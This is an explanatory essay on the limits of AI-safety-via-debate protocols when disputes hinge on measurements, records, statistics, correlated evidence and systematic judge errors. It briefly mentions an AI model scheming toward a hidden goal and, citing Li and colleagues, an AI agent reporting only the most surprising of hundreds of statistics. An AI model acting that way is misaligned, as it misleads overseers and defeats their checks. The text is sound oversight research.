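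Suppose Alice says that a new alloy melts below 650 °C, and Bob disputes it. In the model, the answer depends only on the written question and chance. But a real melting point also depends on the exact mixture and the pressure, so if Alice doesn't mention that her sample contained 2% tin, the judge will be testing a different alloy. Repeated runs of the experiment must also be independent, which they aren't if the furnace wears out with use, and the judge may need millions of them.

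An honest debater has to argue for whatever the judge's instrument will show, even if the thermometer reads 15 degrees too high, just as it has to argue for a lawyer's mistaken answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

Measurements can also be harder for the debaters to predict than human judgements. A language model is trained on many human opinions, so it may be able to predict a lawyer's, but it may have no basis for predicting the melting point of an alloy that nobody has made. In that case, Bob doesn't know which of Alice's readings to dispute unless he can run the experiment himself.

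### How often the judge can repeat a measurement

A bench assay (a routine laboratory test, such as measuring how fast an enzyme breaks down sugar) comes closest to the model. If a yes-or-no assay is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is wrong 0.7% of the time. But if all three runs use the same contaminated chemicals, they will probably be wrong together, so it is better to have a different laboratory do the repeats.

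A judge could also repeat a clinical trial, but this would take years and a new group of patients. Suppose 2,500 patients take a drug, another 2,500 take a placebo, and the drug reduces the risk of death from 10% to 8%. The trial will find 50 fewer deaths in the drug group on average, but chance could easily make the difference 30 or 70. If Alice reports 70 and a second trial finds 30, both counts may be correct. The second trial is good evidence about the drug but very weak evidence about whether Alice counted the deaths in her own trial correctly.

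Even when an experiment is easy to repeat, repeating it can show only what usually happens under certain conditions. A claim about what happened on one occasion needs a record of that occasion.

An eruption can't be repeated, so a judge can check a claim about it only against records. If Alice claims that the ash over a volcano reached 12 kilometres at noon on a certain day, the volcano's next eruption won't show whether she was right. A test that destroys its only sample can't be repeated either. If she burned an entire meteorite fragment to measure its carbon, the judge has only her figures.

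### Why bisection stops at the event

In a dispute about a program, the judge can load Alice's claimed midpoint state and continue from there. This is rarely possible with a physical process. Suppose Alice grows bacteria for 16 days and reports that a drug-resistant strain took over. Her checkpoint is the number of cells on day 8, and Bob disputes the second half. To check that half, the judge would need a culture in the same state as hers on day 8. But besides the number of cells, what happens next depends on which mutations they carry, how much food is left and much else that she didn't write down.

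Many different cultures match the debater's cell count, so if the judge's culture turns out differently, she can say that hers was another kind. In a computation, she can be held to a hash of the full state, but nobody can write down the full state of a culture.

Unlike an eruption, some physical processes can be stored partway through. Microbiologists can freeze part of a culture and revive it later, so a tube frozen on day 8 would be a real checkpoint. The judge could start from it, although chance mutations might still lead to a different result. Similarly, chemists can often store a substance from the middle of a long synthesis.

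Bisection works normally on the analysis of an instrument's recorded readings, because that analysis is a program. But both sides have to accept the readings as input. If Bob disputes them, the debate ends at a claim such as "reading 412,007 was 3.2 volts". No rule derives this number from an earlier state, so the judge needs some other reason to believe it.

### What a record can prove

Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. Debaters may show the judge small parts of something too large to read, but only if they can't fake those parts.

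They built a website to try this out with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about which it is, and may each reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the picture. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they played it only informally. A debater can benefit from the rule without revealing a pixel. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't use his one pixel to refute her, he is in effect admitting she is right.

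The website guarantees that the pixels are genuine. A dispute about an experiment needs another source for that guarantee, and it must be in place before Alice knows what Bob will challenge.

One option is an instrument that signs its readings. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. If each signed entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, Alice can't change or remove a reading in the middle of the log without breaking the chain. If she publishes the latest hash every evening, she also proves that the log existed by then. But a signature doesn't show what the sensor was measuring, so she could have held the thermometer in a cup of warm water. It also doesn't show whether she ran the experiment ten times with ten instruments and handed over only the most favorable log.

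Giving Bob his own instrument would probably help more than a better signature. If each side has its own station near the volcano, their logs can be compared much like the rival traces of two servers. But the judge can't repeat the measurement at the point where the logs first differ, so the difference shows only that at least one log is wrong or that the stations measured different things.

Alice can also keep part of a sample. If she burns half of the meteorite fragment and seals the rest, the judge can have the sealed half tested to check her claim about the fragment's carbon. The test shows what is in the container now, but not that it came from the meteorite or that it stayed unchanged in storage. It helps if she gives Bob a piece before either of them starts. A judge with ten pieces can also make at most ten destructive tests.

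A preregistered analysis plan, which researchers publish before they collect or examine their data, protects against a different kind of cheating, in which they pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. Suppose a drug does nothing, and Alice can analyse her trial in 20 unrelated ways, each with a 5% chance of making the drug look effective by luck. If she can try them all before choosing, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one that makes the drug look effective, compared with 5% if she has to name one in advance.

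A plan written as a program is best for bisection because it fixes every step from the readings to the result, whereas a plan in words can be reinterpreted, as "the iceberg" was. Neither kind of plan shows that the data are real or that the analysis is sensible. The publication date doesn't prove that she hadn't already seen the data unless the judge also knows when she collected them.

### The slinky that nobody could explain

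Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI, who ran debates about physics in 2019, decided not to use questions that rested on observation alone. They had tried a question about the surprising behaviour of slinkies, toys made from a long, loose spring. Videos clearly show what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it. The team therefore looked for questions that debaters could answer because they understood the problem. They did not expect or require debate to work when a debater's only argument is that the evidence supports their answer.

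Such a debater struggles because narrowing a dispute requires an argument with parts, and "I have seen it happen" has none. A dishonest opponent can build a long explanation of the wrong answer out of real physics. The honest debater then has to find the flaw, which is hard for someone who doesn't understand the spring either.

But the honest debater could win at once by playing the video, if the rules allowed it and the judge trusted it. The team was choosing questions that would test reasoning, so its decision isn't evidence that debate fails when debaters can show what they saw. If the video were allowed, the debaters would be left to dispute whether it is genuine and whether it shows the same set-up as the question, such as the same kind of spring released in the same way.

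### Choosing between two models with one measurement

When a judge can make very few measurements, the choice of measurements matters. *Refereed Learning* studies a judge who must choose the more accurate of two prediction models with help from two competing debaters, at least one of whom is honest. The judge can run the models on any input but can't see how they work. The paper's example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, a laboratory may have to make and purify the proteins, then image them with an electron microscope at very low temperature.

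Suppose there are a million pairs of proteins, and each model predicts for every pair whether the two bind. The models disagree about only 1,000 pairs. Alice's model is wrong about 400 of these, Bob's is wrong about the other 600, and both are right about everything else. If the judge tests 1,000 pairs chosen at random from the full million, on average only one will be a pair on which the models disagree. If the judge instead tests 100 pairs chosen at random from the 1,000 disagreements, Alice's model, the better one, will be right about more of them than Bob's about 97% of the time.

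The judge draws such a pair by picking a random number up to 1,000, say 614, and asking the debaters for the 614th disagreement in an agreed order. The debaters can prove their answer with the counting game from the dispute over primes, this time counting the disagreements that come before that pair. At the end, the judge runs both models on a single pair. No laboratory work is needed up to this point.

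The main theorem covers models whose predictions are either right or wrong. With only one measurement, the judge ends up with a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, except with a small probability β. With a single untrusted helper, the judge would have to measure almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee.

If some errors are worse than others, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 1 + ε to 3 + ε. One model might make a single very large error, and picking among the disagreements with equal probability would probably miss it. The protocol is therefore more likely to pick inputs where the two predictions are further apart. If two predicted distances differ by 10 units, at least one of them is off by 5 or more.

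#### Who does the other measurements

Under the theorem, the judge makes only one measurement and the debaters make the rest. As with the oracle questions earlier, the judge checks only the first result on which the debaters differ. By the protocol's formula, it takes about 660 pairs to guarantee, with 99% probability, an error rate at most twice that of the better model. For a factor of 1.1, it takes about 32,500. If the debaters can't do laboratory work, the judge has to make all these measurements.

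Passing measurements to the debaters can also fail if measurements sometimes go wrong by chance. Suppose Alice is honest but her equipment is wrong 5% of the time, while Bob's is nearly perfect. Bob can report the truth until Alice makes her first mistake, on average at the twentieth pair. The judge measures that pair, sees that Bob was right, and trusts him for the remaining 640 or so pairs, so Bob can now lie about them. *Refereed Learning* mentions that with one extra measurement, the judge can let Alice expose a later lie. But the judge would then have caught both debaters in an error and couldn't safely rely on either of them.

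A bigger obstacle is the amount of computing the debaters may need to find inputs on which the models disagree. In general, they may have to try every possible input, and a protein made of 100 amino acids, each of 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Letting everyone read the models' code doesn't remove the problem, because a fast general method would also solve problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time. The paper shows that the search becomes manageable if each model depends on only a few features of the input and everyone knows which ones.

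The task is easier if the judge accepts a fixed margin of error η. To choose a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better one's, a judge without help needs on the order of 10,000 measurements. In an earlier method with one untrusted helper, the helper makes about 10,000 measurements and the judge about 100. With two debaters, the judge again needs only one. But a fixed margin gives the makers of a model less reason to improve it, since the judge can't reliably tell a model that is wrong 1% of the time from a perfect one.

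*Refereed Learning* also proves that the judge must be able to choose what to measure. A judge who receives only random examples needs at least 1/η of them, even with two debaters, because a liar can claim his model is perfect and nobody can refute him until an example turns up on which the models differ. A judge comparing two ways of forecasting eruptions has this problem, since nobody can cause an eruption on which the forecasts would differ. This judge would have to wait for at least 1,000 eruptions to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

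### Rival scientists who agreed on a test

Rival scientists sometimes agree on a test before they know the result, as the Cogitate consortium did for two theories of consciousness. This is only an analogy to debate, since nobody bisected a dispute or named a winner, and both theories could fail. But it shows how much rivals can commit to in advance and what they may still disagree about afterwards.

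According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for testing the theories' contrasting predictions, and its co-authors include leading proponents of both.

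Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging (120 people), magnetic sensors outside the head (102), or electrodes already implanted inside patients' skulls (34). Both camps had agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. These teams refined their methods on data from a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

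| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can one read off what a person sees? | Predicted the back of the brain, and researchers could read both the kind of image and its orientation there | Predicted the prefrontal cortex too, but researchers could read the kind of image there and mostly not its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Predicted lasting activity at the back, which 25 of 657 electrodes showed, but information about face orientation faded after half a second | Predicted bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and disappears, but none of 655 electrodes showed both in the main analysis |
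| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the brain, but researchers found only brief synchrony | Predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, which the preregistered measure missed and another measure found |

Both theories made predictions that failed, but the workspace theory's failure is harder to explain away. Workspace theorists could suggest that the second burst occurred but the electrodes missed it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* rejects this because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and sites elsewhere in the brain responded when it disappeared. The synchrony result is more open to dispute. The preregistered measure is sensitive to noise, which was a good reason to try another, but preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the measure after they see the data.

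The consortium declined to give a verdict, and proponents of the workspace theory published their own reading of the same data. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen part of the difficulty. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a separate proposal about where in the brain to find it, and the experiment tested only the proposed location. A theorist can therefore change the location and keep the core. The plan specified which results would challenge a theory but didn't require anyone to abandon it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, thinks the two theories' aims are too different and the methods too coarse for a single experiment to decide between them.

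The consortium has made recordings public, including those described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so a sceptic can rerun an analysis and look for the step where it goes wrong. Checking the brain responses themselves requires testing new subjects. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to do this with monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from another collaboration, sets out a test of a single prediction of integrated information theory, that differences in how neurons are connected distort a person's sense of space even where the neurons are inactive.

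## Disputes about statistics, models and the weight of evidence

Alice and Bob may accept every entry in an instrument's log and still disagree about what the log shows. If they disagree about a figure one of them calculated from it, such as an average, bisection works well.

Suppose a weather station has logged 2²⁰ (about a million) temperatures with a mean of 14.300 °C, but Alice claims the mean is 14.301 °C. She then gives a mean for each half of the log, and the two must average 14.301 °C. At least one of them must be too high by 0.001 °C or more, since otherwise their average would be too high by less than that. Bob, who can average any part of the log himself, names such a half, and Alice splits it in the same way. After 20 rounds, she has to claim that a single reading was at least 0.001 °C higher than its logged value, and the judge checks that reading in the log.

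Rounding does little harm here. If the judge lets the average of each pair of means differ from the figure above it by up to a millionth of a degree, Alice can shift the overall mean by at most 20 millionths of a degree. In the chaotic run of the logistic map, however, an allowance of one millionth per step let her choose the result.

Many other statistics reduce to sums or counts. The variance can be computed from the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares, and Alice can defend a median by counting the readings below it, the same way she counted primes.

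The 20 rounds are one of the two drawbacks that Irving and colleagues see in debating a mean. Alice can finish in two rounds by giving 1,024 means at a time, but then the judge has more to read.

The other difficulty, finding subsets that the judge understands, is harder to quantify. A subset such as "readings 1 to 524,288" is clear enough. But suppose the data are a million customer complaints, and Alice claims that a third of them are serious. If she splits them by topic, into delivery and staff, a person can follow the argument, but a complaint about a rude courier may end up in both groups or in neither. Splitting them by complaint number avoids this, but then the debaters need an exact count of the serious complaints in an arbitrary batch, and general knowledge about couriers won't help them find it.

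### Reviewing the studies on caffeine

The review of caffeine and learning in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper computes a statistic from inputs that require human judgement. Following the researcher's written plan, Alice excludes studies with clear flaws and keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. She combines them with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, and uses meta-regression to look for study features that explain the differences. She also quotes the passages that justify each decision. Suppose she excludes one trial because the students knew whether they were getting caffeine, and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would call this a clear flaw. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge sends only this question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call it a clear flaw is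 close enough to 3/4.

The raters' answers test Alice's prediction, not her decision to leave out the trial. If 95% of them see the flaw, she loses, although they agree with her even more than she expected. This makes sense in the sampling protocol because her probability determines how often a random draw removes the trial from the review. If her probability is 3/4 and caffeine seems to help only when the trial is out, the answer is "yes" in about 75% of runs, which is above the 2/3 that the theorem requires. If the raters split 60 to 40, the answer would be "yes" in 60% of runs, and the theorem wouldn't apply. That seems reasonable, because a conclusion is contested if it depends on one contested exclusion.

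Bob can dispute many other things about how Alice followed the plan. He can name a trial that her search missed, check how many weeks a trial lasted, or bisect the calculation in the random-effects model. But he can't object that six weeks is too short, that exam results are a poor measure of learning, or that journals may have rejected the trials in which caffeine did nothing. These are faults in the plan, and Alice was only asked to follow it.

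In the version where Alice writes and justifies the plan herself, Bob can dispute her claim that six weeks is long enough. Raters then settle the dispute, and their answer is only as reliable as their knowledge of how such trials work.

A plan can also pass every check and still mislead, because Alice may have picked it for its result. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Five choices between two acceptable options, such as six weeks or eight, give her 32 plans to try. Li and colleagues mention a similar danger in social science research, where an AI agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report the most surprising one because nobody thought to forbid it. The trace of the submitted analysis doesn't show the other plans Alice tried, so Bob can't point to a bad step. His best reply is to run some of the other plans and show that they give different answers.

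### One weak point among many

Under Irving and colleagues' rules, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, however many she makes, whereas speakers in debating competitions lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues need their rule so that the judge can follow a single line of argument instead of the whole tree.

The rule works for a proof, which fails if any step fails, but not for a cumulative argument. Suppose five independent studies each found a result that is three times as likely if caffeine helps as if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the five together give odds of 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1 (a probability of 99.6%). If Bob shows that one of the studies is worthless, the odds are still 81 to 1 (98.8%). He has found a real flaw, but it hardly changes the conclusion, so a judge who declares him the winner has probably rejected a true claim.

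Irving and colleagues' remedy is to have the debaters state how confident they are in each point. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it. This protects an honest Alice, who can include a poor study as long as she gives it little weight.

But a dishonest Alice can also exploit it, because small exaggerations multiply. Suppose 20 studies provide no evidence either way, but she rates each result as 1.5 times as likely if caffeine helps than if it doesn't. Together, her ratings give odds of more than 3,000 to 1. Bob can challenge any of the 20, but he has to convince the judge that the right figure is 1 rather than 1.5. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that such debates need testing.

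They also say that narrowing down a summary of the evidence works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not work in general. Independent evidence meets this condition because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The total weight of the evidence is therefore a sum, which Bob can bisect like the sum of the temperatures.

If the pieces of evidence are related, their separate weights no longer add up to the right total. Two studies of the same students count for little more than one. Alice can still write the total as a sum if she weighs each study given the ones before it. But to check the weight she gives the twentieth study, the judge has to consider the nineteen before it, so the last step of the debate is no longer small.

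Li and colleagues' protocol can count papers instead of using odds. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it, so checking 17 of them at random catches her with 99% probability. As with the nine studies, Bob can object if her majority is too narrow.

This works well once everyone accepts the rule for combining the papers, but in disputes about the weight of evidence, people often disagree about the rule itself. One side may think that a large trial should count for more than ten small ones.

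### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also focus on related evidence in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain results whose errors are linked. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new AI model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave.

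Suppose that, if the theory is right, each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten papers bring the odds to 1,024 to 1, or a risk of about 0.1%. If the theory is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the risk is still 50%. A 10% chance that the theory is wrong therefore makes the overall risk about 5%. This is about fifty times the risk calculated by treating the papers as independent, even though no paper contains a mistake in its own analysis.

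If Bob knows about such a link, he can point it out, and "papers 3 and 7 use the same data" is an easy claim to check. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about links that nobody has noticed, such as habits that AI researchers share because they are copies of one model, or biases that human reviewers share. They add that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, if two coins are tossed and a third result is counted as heads when the first two differ, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

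Asking an AI agent to pick a few key papers would make the links simpler, but we would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which, and how strongly. Once both debaters accept such a network, the overall probability follows from a calculation that Bob can bisect. He can also propose adding a missing link, but the strength of each link remains a matter of judgement.

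Prover-estimator debate handles part of this problem because Bob's estimate for one subclaim can depend on the earlier ones, but he still has to know how the subclaims are related.

### A correct run of a wrong model

Even if every step of a simulation follows the rule, the rule may not describe the world accurately. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted, even after he allowed for the pull of the other planets. The modern figure for the difference is about 43 arcseconds per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Suppose the simulation of a trillion one-hour steps includes a planet like Mercury and uses Newton's laws. Over 114 million years, the simulation would miss about 38 full turns of the orbit, but Bob couldn't name a step that breaks the rule.

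Checking his calculations again wouldn't have told Le Verrier what was wrong. He suspected an undiscovered planet close to the Sun, a reasonable guess because he had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The equations had been good enough for Uranus, where the model was only missing a planet, but they were at fault for Mercury. Einstein explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit with general relativity in 1915.

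Assumptions can also greatly affect the results of models that guide policy. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) compares versions of a simulated COVID-19 epidemic. Replacing permanent immunity with immunity that has a 180-day waning period raises the peak by 22.3% and adds 15,240 deaths. Replacing a population that mixes evenly with a network of contacts raises the peak by 14.9% and adds 8,855 deaths. These figures compare one simulation with another, so they don't show which assumptions are right. Alice could successfully defend any of these runs in a debate about whether she had followed the rule.

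Debaters can still break down parts of model validation, the work of testing whether a model is good enough for its purpose.

| Question about the model | How a debate could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the program match the written equations? | Bob names a line of code, and the judge compares it with the equation |
| Do shorter time steps change the result? | Alice reruns the program with shorter steps, and Bob can bisect either run |
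| Does a parameter come from the study that Alice cites? | The judge looks it up |
| How accurate were the predictions on data that nobody used to build the model? | The average error is a mean, so Bob can trace it to one prediction and one observation |
| Does the parameter suit this population? | Human raters judge it |
| Does the model leave out anything important? | Bob can suggest something, but the judge needs expertise or new data |
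| Will the model hold in conditions that nobody has observed? | Existing data can't settle it directly |

Debaters can also break down a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each assumption affects the result. *VECMAtk* (2020) presents tools for such work and uses them to calculate what share of the variation in a flu and coronavirus simulator's predicted deaths each of six parameters caused on its own. In the first twenty days, every parameter had a significant effect except the recovery period for cases that weren't mild. Later, the infection rate and the recovery period for mild cases mattered most.

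Such shares come from sums over many runs. If an analysis used 2¹⁴ runs (about 16,000) of 2²⁰ steps each, Bob could find a faulty run in 14 rounds and the faulty step within it in another 20. But the researchers also had to choose a range of likely values for each parameter, and a parameter can look unimportant because its range is too narrow. An effect that the equations leave out has no parameter to vary, so the analysis can't reveal it.

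### Mistakes that judges share

When a dispute comes down to human judgement, even experts may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. If a debate in 1880 had ended with the question of whether light needs a medium, the debater who said yes would have won. Polling a thousand physicists would only have made that result more certain. Experiments and a new theory eventually changed physicists' minds, but a debate that ends with a poll doesn't include that process.

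Irving and colleagues raise a related problem that psychologists call belief bias, in which judges may accept a bad argument because they already believe its conclusion. The remedies Irving and colleagues suggest include training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and taking a majority vote.

A majority vote helps much less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

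ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If each judge errs with probability ε = 0.1, the variance of the fraction of judges who err is 0.09 for a single judge and 0.01 for nine judges who err independently. If the correlation ρ between any two judges' errors is 0.5, nine judges reduce the variance only to 0.05, and no number of judges brings it below 0.045. In the paper's tests, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

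Debate may correct some mistaken beliefs, depending on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that human judges improved. Results for AI judges varied. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in methods of this kind.

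UK AISI's 2025 *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explicitly assumes good human input, meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people judge in debates. The sketch treats random errors as harmless because they should average out over training, but it needs a limit on systematic errors, both in the human judges and in the model that imitates them during training.

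Researchers could test human judges on mathematics, where they can check the answers, but good results there may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers can look for known biases, though judges may also have unknown ones. The sketch doesn't settle how low the error rate has to be, and it describes getting good human input as one of the hardest parts of the argument.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a rule for cases where nobody knows which of the judge's answers are wrong. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and lets Bob choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors in any such set.

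The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Suppose ε is 1%, and questions about caffeine make up 0.1% of those that people normally face. Bob can replace every answer about caffeine, so Alice can't win any debate that depends on those answers. A comment under Irving's post makes the same objection with an example about whether computer programs ever stop. Researchers could instead count only the questions that debates end with, which they can observe once they have trained the debaters. But a judge who gets 99% of everyday questions right may do much worse on these, because dishonest debaters will steer towards questions the judge gets wrong.

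Bob's choices may also be too many to write down. Irving suggests making a copy of Bob at an early stage and asking it, for each question, whether to reject the judge's answer. The copy returns to its original state after every question, and one can test it on random questions to check it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

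Nobody can measure ε directly on questions whose true answers are unknown. One reply under the post suggests raising ε until the debaters stop making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little. That would show how many errors the debaters' arguments can tolerate, but the judge might still make more errors than that.
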